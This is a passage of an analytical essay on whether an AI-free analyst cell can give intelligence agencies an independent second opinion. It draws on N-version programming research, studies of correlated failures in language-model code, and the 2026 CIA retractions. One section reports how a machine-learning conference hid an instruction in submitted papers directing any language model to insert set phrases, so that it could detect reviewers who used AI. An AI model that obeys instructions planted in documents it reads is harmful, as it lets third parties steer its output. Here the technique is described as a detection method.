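In 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though the State Department's analysts partially dissented. Investigators found none after the invasion. Congress responded to this failure and to the September 11 attacks with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for alternative analysis, which it also calls red-team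 analysis. The director must also assign a person or office to ensure that finished intelligence is objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources.

In 2005, a commission on the Iraq failure went further and called for a formal system of competing analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome", as Marchio quotes it. With Team B in mind, the commission added that such groups shouldn't only take positions more hawkish than the official one.

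Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, turned the act's general aims into rules for analysts. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists its five standards. Four repeat the aims of the act, and the fifth consists of nine rules of tradecraft, such as explaining uncertainty and separating evidence from assumptions. One of the nine requires analysts to systematically evaluate alternative hypotheses about what is happening and what might happen next. According to Gerber, a 2015 revision made analysts record why they set the alternatives aside.

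These are good rules, but they govern what a paper contains, not who writes it. In the launcher example, each of the three staffs could comply fully by adding a paragraph on the possibility of an attack and explaining why it seemed unlikely, while all three relied on the same translation. An analyst could even ask the model that drafted the main judgement to draft the alternative. McMahon notes that the directive doesn't explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, and wants a revision that makes the human analyst clearly responsible for the result. McMahon also argues that an AI tool must cite its source documents so that analysts can check them. That would help with the launchers only if the citation led back to the recording, and not just to the translated transcript.

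The directive could also cause problems for an AI-free team. If another office's software finds an important report, the team has to take it into account or fall short of the standard on using all available sources.

### What kept these units independent

Direct access to the head of the agency was probably the most valuable protection. Tenet's backing got the Red Cell started, whereas Colby's staff debated his idea until it was abandoned. However, a unit that depends on one person's trust can lose its influence when that person leaves, as the Israeli history shows. Writing the unit into law would make it harder to close, but the 2004 act protects the function of alternative analysis, which an agency can perform without keeping any particular team. In 2011 the American agencies dismantled their formal structure for strategic warning, part of which officials had once described as insurance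 against another Pearl Harbor.

The Dutch military intelligence service has kept a devil's advocate since 2008. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, describes a small team with full access to information that reports to the service's director and discusses its findings with the analysts it criticises. Claver holds the post and, unsurprisingly, judges it favourably, but is frank about the difficulties. When budgets tightened from 2012, the director had the team design a system for matching spending to intelligence needs. This work may have helped the team survive, but it also led some departments to see its members as management's inspectors instead of colleagues.

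Access has become harder to provide. In the 1970s it meant permission to read the files. Claver says that by the mid-2010s the Dutch team's main problem was keeping its access to data systems, and the team now examines data, models and algorithms as well as finished papers. Michael reviews Israeli authors who worry that their unit is falling behind the research division in size and technical skill. An AI-free team would have the same trouble, because it would need to understand the software well enough to know what the software had left out.

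There is less evidence on rotation. Shryock's argument favours it, because a challenger who stays for years will pick up the preconceptions of those around them. The Red Cell's experience also supports rotation, since its readers grew used to its manner. But Kuperwasser thinks analysts listened to the Israeli unit because its officers were experienced and well regarded, and a newcomer on a one-year posting wouldn't be. For a cell that has to know one missile force well, staggered postings of several years seem a sensible compromise.

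An AI-free team might avoid ritual dissent, which is one of the recurring failures. Claver cites research showing that genuine disagreement improves decisions more than staged disagreement does. Readers can always attribute a devil's advocate's objections to the assigned role, but they can't do this with analysts who simply work without AI. If such analysts agree with the main assessment nine times and object the tenth, their objection should carry more weight. Their manager would have to avoid asking them to be provocative.

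### The 2026 retractions

Freedom to publish gives analysts less protection if a later director can withdraw their work. On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. The same board had asked for Team B when it was called the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. An internal review under Michael Ellis, the deputy director, who also leads the agency's adoption of AI, agreed with the board.

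The agency's reason was that the 19 products fell short of its tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. It released redacted versions of three, on women's role in recruitment to white extremist groups (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). The 2020 paper dates from President Trump's first term, so the withdrawn work wasn't all done under Democratic presidents. Ratcliffe said that the released papers didn't meet the agency's standards of impartiality and that it had a duty to correct the record.

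An agency should be able to retract bad work, and 19 papers out of hundreds is a small share. But outsiders can't judge the 16 that remain secret, and the president appoints both the director and the board. Directive 203 requires political independence partly to protect analysts from their superiors, and here their superiors used that requirement to withdraw the analysts' work. They may have been right in every case, but analysts will still notice which subjects the three published examples have in common.

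Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers that only silence keeps their jobs safe. The retractions alone don't establish this, because the CIA's announcement mentions no action against the people who wrote the 19 papers. But if Curlee is right about the general mood, people in a human-only cell would feel it more than those in most offices. Everyone would know which dozen people had written the dissent, whereas a model has no clearance to lose if it produces an unwelcome alternative.

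## When do separate channels make the same mistake?

Anyone who sets up a devil's advocate or a second team assumes that people who work apart will make different mistakes. Intelligence services have seldom been able to test this assumption because they rarely have many cases with a known answer. Software engineers, however, can run a program a million times and count its failures. Their results suggest that keeping teams apart prevents far fewer shared mistakes than people expect, and that giving them different methods may prevent more.

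### The missile-interception experiment

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one written specification. All the versions run at once, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. Separately written versions might have different faults, unlike copies of one program, which share them all. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, and engineers soon used two-version software in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million runs. At least one writer trusted this calculation enough to suggest buying the software by mail order from hobbyists.

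*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

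Individually, the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

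Some of the shared faults were subtle. Three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with the limited precision the program used. The students hadn't copied from each other, since the shared faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different people went wrong in the same places.

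Voting still helped on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that the average group of three programs from this experiment was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized the experiment for years, saying it had tested casual classroom programming rather than the rigorous process they recommended. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

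In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics had counted the wrong thing, because a voting program compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. This had happened often in their experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. The critics had also never tested statistically whether their versions failed independently. A NASA team that included Kelly ran such a test on 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and also found that the failures were related. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students.

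The reply also criticised the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms. The six programs therefore had little room to differ. Similarly, an intelligence agency's common rules on sourcing and structure make papers easier to compare, but a second team adds less if the agency also prescribes how to reason about the question.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one particular problem. They did not say that N-version programming was useless, although people have often cited their experiment as a reason not to use it.

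### Why isolation isn't enough

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why teams that never communicate should still fail together. Let θ be the chance that a version fails on a given case, if we pick the version at random from all those that programmers might write. Easy cases have a θ near zero, and hard cases have a high one. On any single case, two isolated teams both fail with probability θ × θ. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over all cases, and by the definition of variance this is:

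E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, so the first term is how often both teams would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. One team's failure is evidence that the case is hard, so the other team is more likely to have failed too.

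An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose analysts answer yes-or-no questions, of which 90 per cent are easy and 10 per cent are hard. Each team gets 1 per cent of the easy questions and 60 per cent of the hard ones wrong, so its average error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 6.9 per cent. If errors were independent, two teams would both be wrong on 0.069² of the questions, or 0.48 per cent. In fact they are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.60², or 3.6 per cent, more than seven times as many. When one team is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

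For a president, this makes agreement between papers weaker evidence. A single paper is wrong 6.9 per cent of the time. When two papers agree, they are wrong 3.9 per cent of the time, but if their errors were independent the figure would be about 0.5 per cent. If a third paper also agrees, the error rate falls only to 2.4 per cent. Following the majority of three papers gives an error rate of 6.5 per cent, hardly better than reading one, because most teams get the hard questions wrong and so the majority does too.

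The teams in this example share no translation, model or informal conversation, so all of the overlap in their errors comes from the difficulty of the questions. If the three staffs in the launcher case also start from one mistranslated intercept, their errors will overlap even more. An agency can therefore put its second team in another building, forbid all contact, and still get far less protection against shared mistakes than it expects.

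### A second channel that finds different cases hard

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues explain the way out with the remark that "what you find difficult, I may find easy". The idea comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, who extended the model to teams that use different methods. If method A has failure chance θA on a given case and method B has θB, the rate of joint failure becomes:

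E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if cases that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

In the invented example, the second team could instead have the same error rates but find a different 10 per cent of the questions hard, with no overlap. On a fifth of the questions, one team would then have a 60 per cent chance of error and the other a 1 per cent chance. On the rest, both would have a 1 per cent chance. Both teams would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01², or about 0.13 per cent of the questions. With partial overlap, the result would fall between this figure and the one for complete overlap.

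| Share of each team's hard questions that are also hard for the other | Both teams wrong | Error rate when the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Half | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| A tenth (equivalent to independence) | 0.48% | 0.55% |
| None | 0.13% | 0.15% |

Even in the half-way case, the joint error rate is almost four times what it would be if the channels were independent. But about half of the joint errors are gone, so a second channel can be useful even when it is well short of independent.

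This is a better argument for an AI-free channel than isolation is, because analysts who work without models use a different method. In the launcher case, a linguist with the original recording would have little trouble with the ambiguous verb, but could never read ten thousand reports of fuel deliveries, in which software might find a pattern at once. Other questions would be hard for both, such as what an undecided adversary will do. The two channels therefore probably share some mistakes but not all, and nobody has measured the overlap for intelligence work.

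Suppose the human-only team is weaker, getting 10 per cent of its easy questions wrong instead of 1, and 60 per cent of its hard ones, so that it errs 15 per cent of the time. If none of its hard questions are hard for the AI-assisted team, both teams are wrong on only 0.74 per cent of questions. If the second team were instead AI-assisted and of the original quality, both would be wrong on 3.6 per cent. The benefit of the human team depends on how it does on the questions that the AI-assisted team gets wrong. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different but much less reliable method can fail even on those questions, and a second version made by the better method would then be safer. False alarms would also remain common, since the human team in this example would be right in only 30 per cent of the disagreements.

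### Programs written by language models

The argument so far depends on people and models finding different cases hard. Programming offers some evidence here, because language models can now write dozens of versions of a program very cheaply.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had trouble finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many instead computed the circle that passes through all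 three, which can be much larger. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and a vote easily suppresses a single bad program. Voting removed the isolated failures but barely reduced those caused by a shared mistake, and nearly a third of the possible groups of three still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each.

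In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and voting among three from a single model achieved 27 per cent. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permits, and a crisis is more like an extreme input than a routine one. Telling a model to produce an unconventional solution made almost no difference to where its programs failed, which suggests that changing the instructions may not be enough to create an independent critic.

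No combination of models in that study did better than the best single model. However, Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time and found that stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, so newer models' failures might overlap less. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also raises the general worry that an extra reviewing model with the same weaknesses adds little protection.

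*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), the closest evidence on people and models, compares human-written and model-written programs for three specifications. The models' failures overlapped with each other, but less than the human programmers' failures did. People and models often struggled with different tests, and adjusting the models' randomness setting did not change this. For one specification, however, some of the models had failure rates similar to the human programmers'.

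This supports the claim that human-only work fails differently, but the evidence comes from three small programming tasks, which differ greatly from judging an adversary's intentions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models learn from human code, mistakes included, so their bugs often resemble common human errors. The two findings are compatible, since a person and a model can make the same kind of mistake on different inputs. But a model trained on decades of published analysis may well have also learned the prevailing expert view of an adversary. If that view is wrong, a human team that shares it would offer no protection against the error.

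### How far the comparison holds

Intelligence assessments have no equivalent of Knight and Leveson's 28th program. The truth may emerge years later or never, and a correct warning can look wrong if the adversary notices the response and calls off the attack. An agency could still run parallel teams on a few hundred routine questions with checkable answers. Over 300 questions, the example's two teams would share about 11 errors if they found the same questions hard, and one or two if their errors were independent, so the agency could probably tell the difference.

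Surprise attacks are too rare to test whether channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that even for software, experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure. No president will face that many crises, so an agency would have to extrapolate from routine questions, and the hard cases could be quite different.

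An adversary also chooses some of the cases, whereas Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random. A government planning an attack will try to make its preparations look like an exercise. If deception raised the share of hard questions in the example from 10 to 50 per cent, two similar teams would both be wrong 18 per cent of the time. An adversary who knew which commercial model an agency used could test deceptions on it in advance. If one team worked without AI, the adversary would at least have to deceive both the model and unaided human analysts.

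Leaders can do better than the software in one respect. A majority vote discards a correct answer if only one version gives it, whereas a president can ask why one paper differs from the others. In the example, all three teams are wrong on 2.2 per cent of the questions, but the majority is wrong on 6.5 per cent. A leader who looked into every disagreement and always found the truth would be wrong on only the 2.2 per cent, but many disagreements about intentions can't be resolved in time. The Swedish railway system could also respond safely to disagreement by turning the signals red. A president facing possible missile launchers has no safe option, since waiting could be disastrous and putting forces on alert could provoke the attack.

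The most serious difference between the experiments and intelligence work may be the quality of the specification. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had corrected, so the tenfold excess of joint failures they found excludes mistakes caused by bad requirements. The equivalent mistake in intelligence is asking the wrong question. If the White House asks whether this year's missile exercise is larger than last year's, three staffs can all answer correctly without considering whether it is an exercise at all. A human-only team given that question would probably do the same.

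In one software project, two groups separately wrote the specification and compared the results before any programming began. Intelligence staffs could do something similar with little effort by having the human-only team, before it sees the official question, write down what it thinks the leader needs to know.

Strict isolation would make a wrong question harder to correct. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because that would have meant restricting conversations between software and system engineers, which help catch errors in the requirements. Airbus used separately written software on several of its aircraft, so experienced engineers have disagreed about whether the gain is worth it. For an AI-free cell, a reasonable compromise would be to let its members discuss the question freely with the leader's office and the other staffs, but keep them from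 seeing anyone else's answer until they have written their own.

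## Can analysis be AI-free if its sources have passed through AI?

Strictly speaking, analysis of most subjects cannot be AI-free. Even an analyst who never opens a chatbot works from intercepts, satellite images and web pages that AI has often translated, filtered, ranked or summarised. This processing can give a human-only cell the same errors as everyone else, however carefully its members isolate themselves. But people can undo some of it in minutes, and a cell that does so for its most important evidence would be much more independent than one that only writes its own papers without AI.

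Whether people can reverse the software's errors depends mainly on whether it distorted a report or left it out. A linguist can replay the recording of a mistranslated order, but nobody has a reason to look for a recording that a filter hid.

### Translation, transcription and summaries

Software often transcribes an intercepted foreign-language conversation and then translates the transcript into English. Static may make the first program drop a "not" or get the name of a town wrong. The second program turns the faulty text into fluent English, which removes the awkwardness that might have made a reader suspicious. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate, or interact in unforeseen ways, when one model works on another's output.

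An average accuracy figure doesn't help the analyst much. If software translates 99 sentences in 100 correctly, a file of 10,000 sentences will contain about 100 mistakes, and the analyst won't know which sentences are wrong. The mistakes will probably cluster in slang, code words and half-finished sentences, all common in military radio traffic. Someone who knows the language can check a sentence in about a minute, but is likely to check only sentences that look odd or matter a lot.

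*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but GPT-5.4 and Claude beat the human writers on coherence. A reader who has only the summary can judge its coherence but can't tell what is missing or wrong. Stronger models have come out since and may have narrowed the gap.

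Models differ widely in how often they invent things. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and reported no unsupported findings from most of them, and an average below 5 per cent for the rest. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about documents they had been given and found fabrication rates from 1.19 per cent to over 25 per cent. It also found that a model's skill at locating facts was only weakly linked to its resistance to making them up, so an agency that picks a model because it finds facts well could get one that invents answers. An analyst can catch an invented claim by opening the source, but Hughes and colleagues point out that checking by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

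### What the software leaves out

Omission can be a much larger problem. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, run with the US standards agency NIST, in which thirteen teams built systems to search about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and write short reports in English. This is quite close to what an intelligence agency wants from such software. Human assessors listed the key facts a good report should contain, and the best system covered about 23 per cent of them.

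The reports behind that figure were limited to 2,000 characters, and a fact counted only if the cited articles supported the sentence containing it. A language model made about a third of the citation judgements and was strict, so true coverage may be somewhat higher. No one wrote reports under the same rules for comparison. With a limit of 10,000 characters, the best system reached 64 per cent, but that result came from an automatic scorer that had given the short reports far higher scores than the human assessors did.

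Distortion was common too, since even the most careful system fully supported only 64 per cent of its sentences. A reader can check for distortion by opening the cited article, but cannot tell from reading a report that it lacks three-quarters of the important facts. One team's short reports cited no Chinese, Russian or Arabic articles, although its longer reports drew on all four languages almost equally. A reader would have had to go through the citations to find this out, and would still not have known what the missing articles contained.

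Filters cause the same problem on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues compare a badly tuned filter to searching the same haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. A filter trained on past crises will send analysts more of what mattered in those crises, and their interest in that material may then steer collection towards more of it.

On the battlefield, software also merges reports before anyone reads them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, discusses Lattice, a system from the arms company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors and filters out what it classes as noise. Lattice isn't publicly known to run on a language model, but Davidovic expects armed forces to use language-model agents for this work. Such an agent might receive a radar reading of a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38, and treat them as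 the same vehicle. That would usually be sensible, but if there were really two vehicles, the map would show only one and the analyst would see no conflict to investigate. The agent could also decide by itself where to point the sensors. Evidence missed this way would never have been recorded, so analysts couldn't recover it by searching the archive later.

Imagery software can raise false alarms and miss real targets. An analyst can check the image and see that a supposed launcher is a lorry, but if the software misses a launcher under new netting, the image may never reach an analyst. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from the data they were trained on. An adversary can speed this up by changing its camouflage. The British decision-makers in Hughes and colleagues' study had more confidence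 in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to explain them. That is reasonable, but upstream software mostly identifies things, so decision-makers may question its omissions least.

An analyst can occasionally notice an omission. Someone who has followed a missile brigade for years may know that it transmits every evening and notice that Tuesday's traffic is missing. This works for regular events but much less well for a single unusual order.

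### Web pages, colleagues' drafts and the question itself

Open sources pose a different problem, because a model may have written the original. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled more than five million web pages and estimated that by August 2026 about 24 per cent of the pages a web crawler can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33 per cent for English-only pages, 17 per cent for pages with no English and 6 per cent for .gov sites, which belong to American public bodies. It was 27.5 per cent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones. The higher share on the least-linked sites is a problem for an analyst who follows a foreign province, because small local sites are often the only ones that cover it.

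Estimates of how much online text is AI-written differ a lot. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. It counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for errors, including missed AI text, which probably explains much of the gap. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite found the AI-written share of new English-language articles had stayed at around half since early 2025.

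AI-written text may be true, for example if a local reporter used a model to tidy up an honest story. But AI makes it harder to count independent sources. When ten sites copied a rumour, analysts used to be able to tell from the identical wording, but a model can rewrite the rumour in ten different ways. An analyst is unlikely to notice this by eye. Detectors are useful for estimating how much AI-written text there is across millions of pages, but they make too many mistakes to establish whether a person wrote a particular page.

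AI can also enter the cell through colleagues' drafts. The CIA's planned AI assistants will triage material, flag trends for analysts and help write key judgements, according to Defense One. A cell that reads other offices' papers for background therefore absorbs a model's phrasing and its selection of material, and its members can tell only if the writers marked the AI's part. Papers from before 2024 are safer, since few analysts then used language models, but they don't cover recent events and may still rely on machine translations.

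A model may even influence which questions the cell is asked. If software flags unusual fuel deliveries, officials will ask about fuel, and the software's flag will have determined the subject however well the cell answers. The cell can't tell from the wording of that question what else officials might have asked. A fixed list of warning questions helps, provided that people drew it up beforehand.

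### Curveball and circular reporting

In circular reporting, one claim reaches analysts by several routes, and each seems to confirm the others. The best-known case predates language models. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball said that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. Germany's intelligence service controlled him, and the CIA never had access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed "almost 100 reports" from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

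In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to produce them. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA data behind this claim relied mainly on information the agency had obtained indirectly from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

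The number of reports was misleading because they weren't independent. Suppose each report, taken alone, raises the odds that the laboratories exist by 10 per cent. A hundred independent reports would multiply the odds by 1.1 to the power of 100, or almost 14,000. A hundred reports that all depend on one man's honesty can't raise the odds nearly as much, because if he is lying they are all worthless. They can still fill in details and show whether he contradicts himself.

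A second informant, whom an Iraqi exile group had brought to the DIA, also described mobile laboratories. The CIA's operations directorate and a foreign service judged that he, too, was a fabricator. So even a separate source can provide false confirmation, particularly when would-be informants can guess what the agencies want to hear.

One machine translation could spread in the same way, only faster. The transcript of the launcher order might feed a database entry, a daily summary, a trend alert and three agencies' papers, and a chatbot might then cite all three to an ambassador. Each item would have its own date and serial number. If a summary omits the original source, later analysts can't easily trace it. Provenance labels that record each processing step would help. Software could also help, since it is good at spotting when a hundred documents share one informant or recording.

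An AI-free team that read every Curveball report carefully would probably have been wrong along with everyone else, because it needed access to Curveball himself. The modern equivalent is access to the recording, which an ally may have reasons not to share. Hughes and colleagues did not study AI-processed intelligence from allies, but recommended it for future research.

### Using AI in secret

A cell can also lose its independence because its own members break the rule against using AI. The best recent evidence comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning, which divided its 2026 peer reviewers into a group that could use language models and a group that had agreed not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper that told any language model to include two particular phrases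 in the review. Staff then inspected every flagged review by hand.

The conference caught 506 reviewers using AI in 795 reviews after they had promised not to. Of these reviewers, 51 had used it in more than half of their reviews. The 795 were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had promised not to must have been higher. Even that rate is a minimum, because the detection method mainly catches people who give a model the whole paper and paste in its answer, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. None of the people caught had strongly preferred the permissive rule. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

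Unlike unpaid reviewers working at home, intelligence analysts use monitored computers and could lose their clearances, which should deter most of them from using AI. But they also face harder deadlines, and a commercial model at home can be much quicker than anything at the office. An analyst might describe the problem to a chatbot in general terms over the weekend and bring back its list of explanations. An instruction hidden in a classified document would not catch this, because the document would not have left the building.

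Some AI use would be accidental, since a search box or word processor may contain a model that the user doesn't think of as AI. An agency should therefore remove these features from the cell's machines and not rely only on a signed promise not to use AI.

### Grades of separation

"AI-free" could mean several things, and a cell should decide which one it is claiming. The grades below run from least to most separation from AI.

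| Grade | What AI may still do | Would it catch the mistranslated "rehearse"? | Would it catch an order that the filter buried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in drafting | Search, summarise, translate and filter | No | No |
| No AI in analysis | Translate, filter and rank | Only if the result looked odd | No |
| Originals for key evidence | Filter and rank | Yes | No |
| A hand-searched slice | Steer collection, and sort everything outside the slice | Yes | Only inside the slice |
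| No AI anywhere upstream | Nothing | Yes | Yes, if anybody got to it |

Banning AI from drafting is the easiest rule to announce and probably the least useful. It stops a model from choosing the words and, to some extent, the explanations. But a cell that wrote every sentence itself from AI summaries would still miss whatever the summaries left out.

### Testing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to go back to the originals. The cell lists the few items its judgement depends on, perhaps four recordings and two images, and people examine each one directly. The agency must therefore keep the originals and link them to the processed versions. The cell also needs permission and working software to open them, which the Dutch devil's advocates found hard to secure. Linguists should listen before they see the machine's translation, because a person who has just read "rehearse" is more likely to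 hear it. This requires enough linguists on duty, even at night. Checking the originals also cannot recover a recording that the filter discarded.

For that, the cell could take random samples of the discarded material. If the filter has wrongly discarded k important recordings, and people listen to a random fraction f of everything discarded, their chance of finding at least one is approximately:

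1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a filter discards two million recordings a day, 20 of which matter, and the cell listens to 300 of them. Its chance of finding at least one of the 20 is 0.3 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to listen to about 280,000 recordings, which would take more than 9,000 hours at two minutes each. Sampling from all the discarded recordings is therefore an impractical way to find a particular order.

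A narrower sample does much better. Suppose 4,000 of the discarded recordings come from the missile force's known frequencies, and 10 of them matter. Listening to 300 of the 4,000 takes the same ten hours but raises the chance of finding at least one important recording to 54 per cent. But a force preparing a surprise might change frequencies, and this sample would then miss its orders.

Agencies could also test the filter by sampling over a longer period, but the results can easily be falsely reassuring. If people check 3,000 discarded recordings over some months and find nothing important, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 discarded recordings matter. With two million discarded each day, nearly 2,000 important ones could still be lost daily. A better test is to plant recordings known to be important and count how many the filter passes on. This measures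 the miss rate directly, at least for the kinds of message that somebody thought to plant.

All of this assumes that the agency stores what the filter rejects, and that a listener would recognise an important recording. A listener might miss one, because a request for extra fuel may sound routine until someone connects it with three others.

Separate collection goes further, because it doesn't depend on the main system's choices. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI floods electronic channels with fakes. Suppose a government generates ten deepfake phone calls for every sensitive real one. Interception would pick up all of them, but an agent inside the government might know which were real. In the launcher case, an agent at the garrison might have seen whether the crews packed for a three-day exercise.

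Mulligan, a former CIA officer, acknowledges the weaknesses of human sources. An agent who has lost access to secrets could give a model the names of colleagues, the layout of the organisation and his own past reports, and get back plausible new stories with faked photographs to match. A fabricator like Curveball could now bring forged documents. Mulligan also suggests that CIA stations let an AI system handle the first contact with walk-ins, strangers who turn up offering secrets, because most of them are useless or dangerous. This might well protect officers, but AI would then filter a channel that a human-only cell would value for being AI-free. Human sources also take years to recruit and may be unable to report within hours, so an agency can't improvise them in a crisis.

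### What a small cell could manage

Keeping AI out of every earlier stage isn't feasible for intercepts, because there are millions of them. A dozen people listening for eight hours without a break would get through about 2,900 two-minute recordings, or 0.14 per cent of two million, and would have no time left to write the paper. Full separation is possible only for evidence that is small in volume, such as a diplomat's conversation or what a military attaché sees from a car. Even then, the cable reporting it has to reach the cell without software ranking or summarising it on the way.

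The same 2,900 recordings would be over 70 per cent of the 4,000 from the missile force. Searching a slice by hand is therefore realistic for one narrow target, and three or four people could cover a useful part of it while the rest of the cell worked on other evidence. The cell should choose the slice before the crisis, from its fixed list of warning questions. For everything else, it can only examine the originals behind its key judgements and accept that software selected which originals it saw.

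The cell should say on the first page of its paper which work on the sources its staff did and which work software did. It might write that its linguists listened to the four recordings behind the main judgement, and that software selected those four from about two million. A president could read that in ten seconds and would learn more from it than from the words "AI-free".

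## Could several different AI models provide the second opinion instead?

Several models can catch some of one another's mistakes, but probably not enough to replace a human team that makes different ones. The idea is attractive because an agency could put the launcher evidence to models from four developers within minutes, at any hour. But models from different developers often fail on the same questions, so agreement among four of them may be only slightly stronger evidence than one model's answer. A human team can add more than another model would, even if the team is less accurate, as long as its mistakes are less closely related to the first model's. How closely the mistakes are related varies a lot by task.

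### How often models err together

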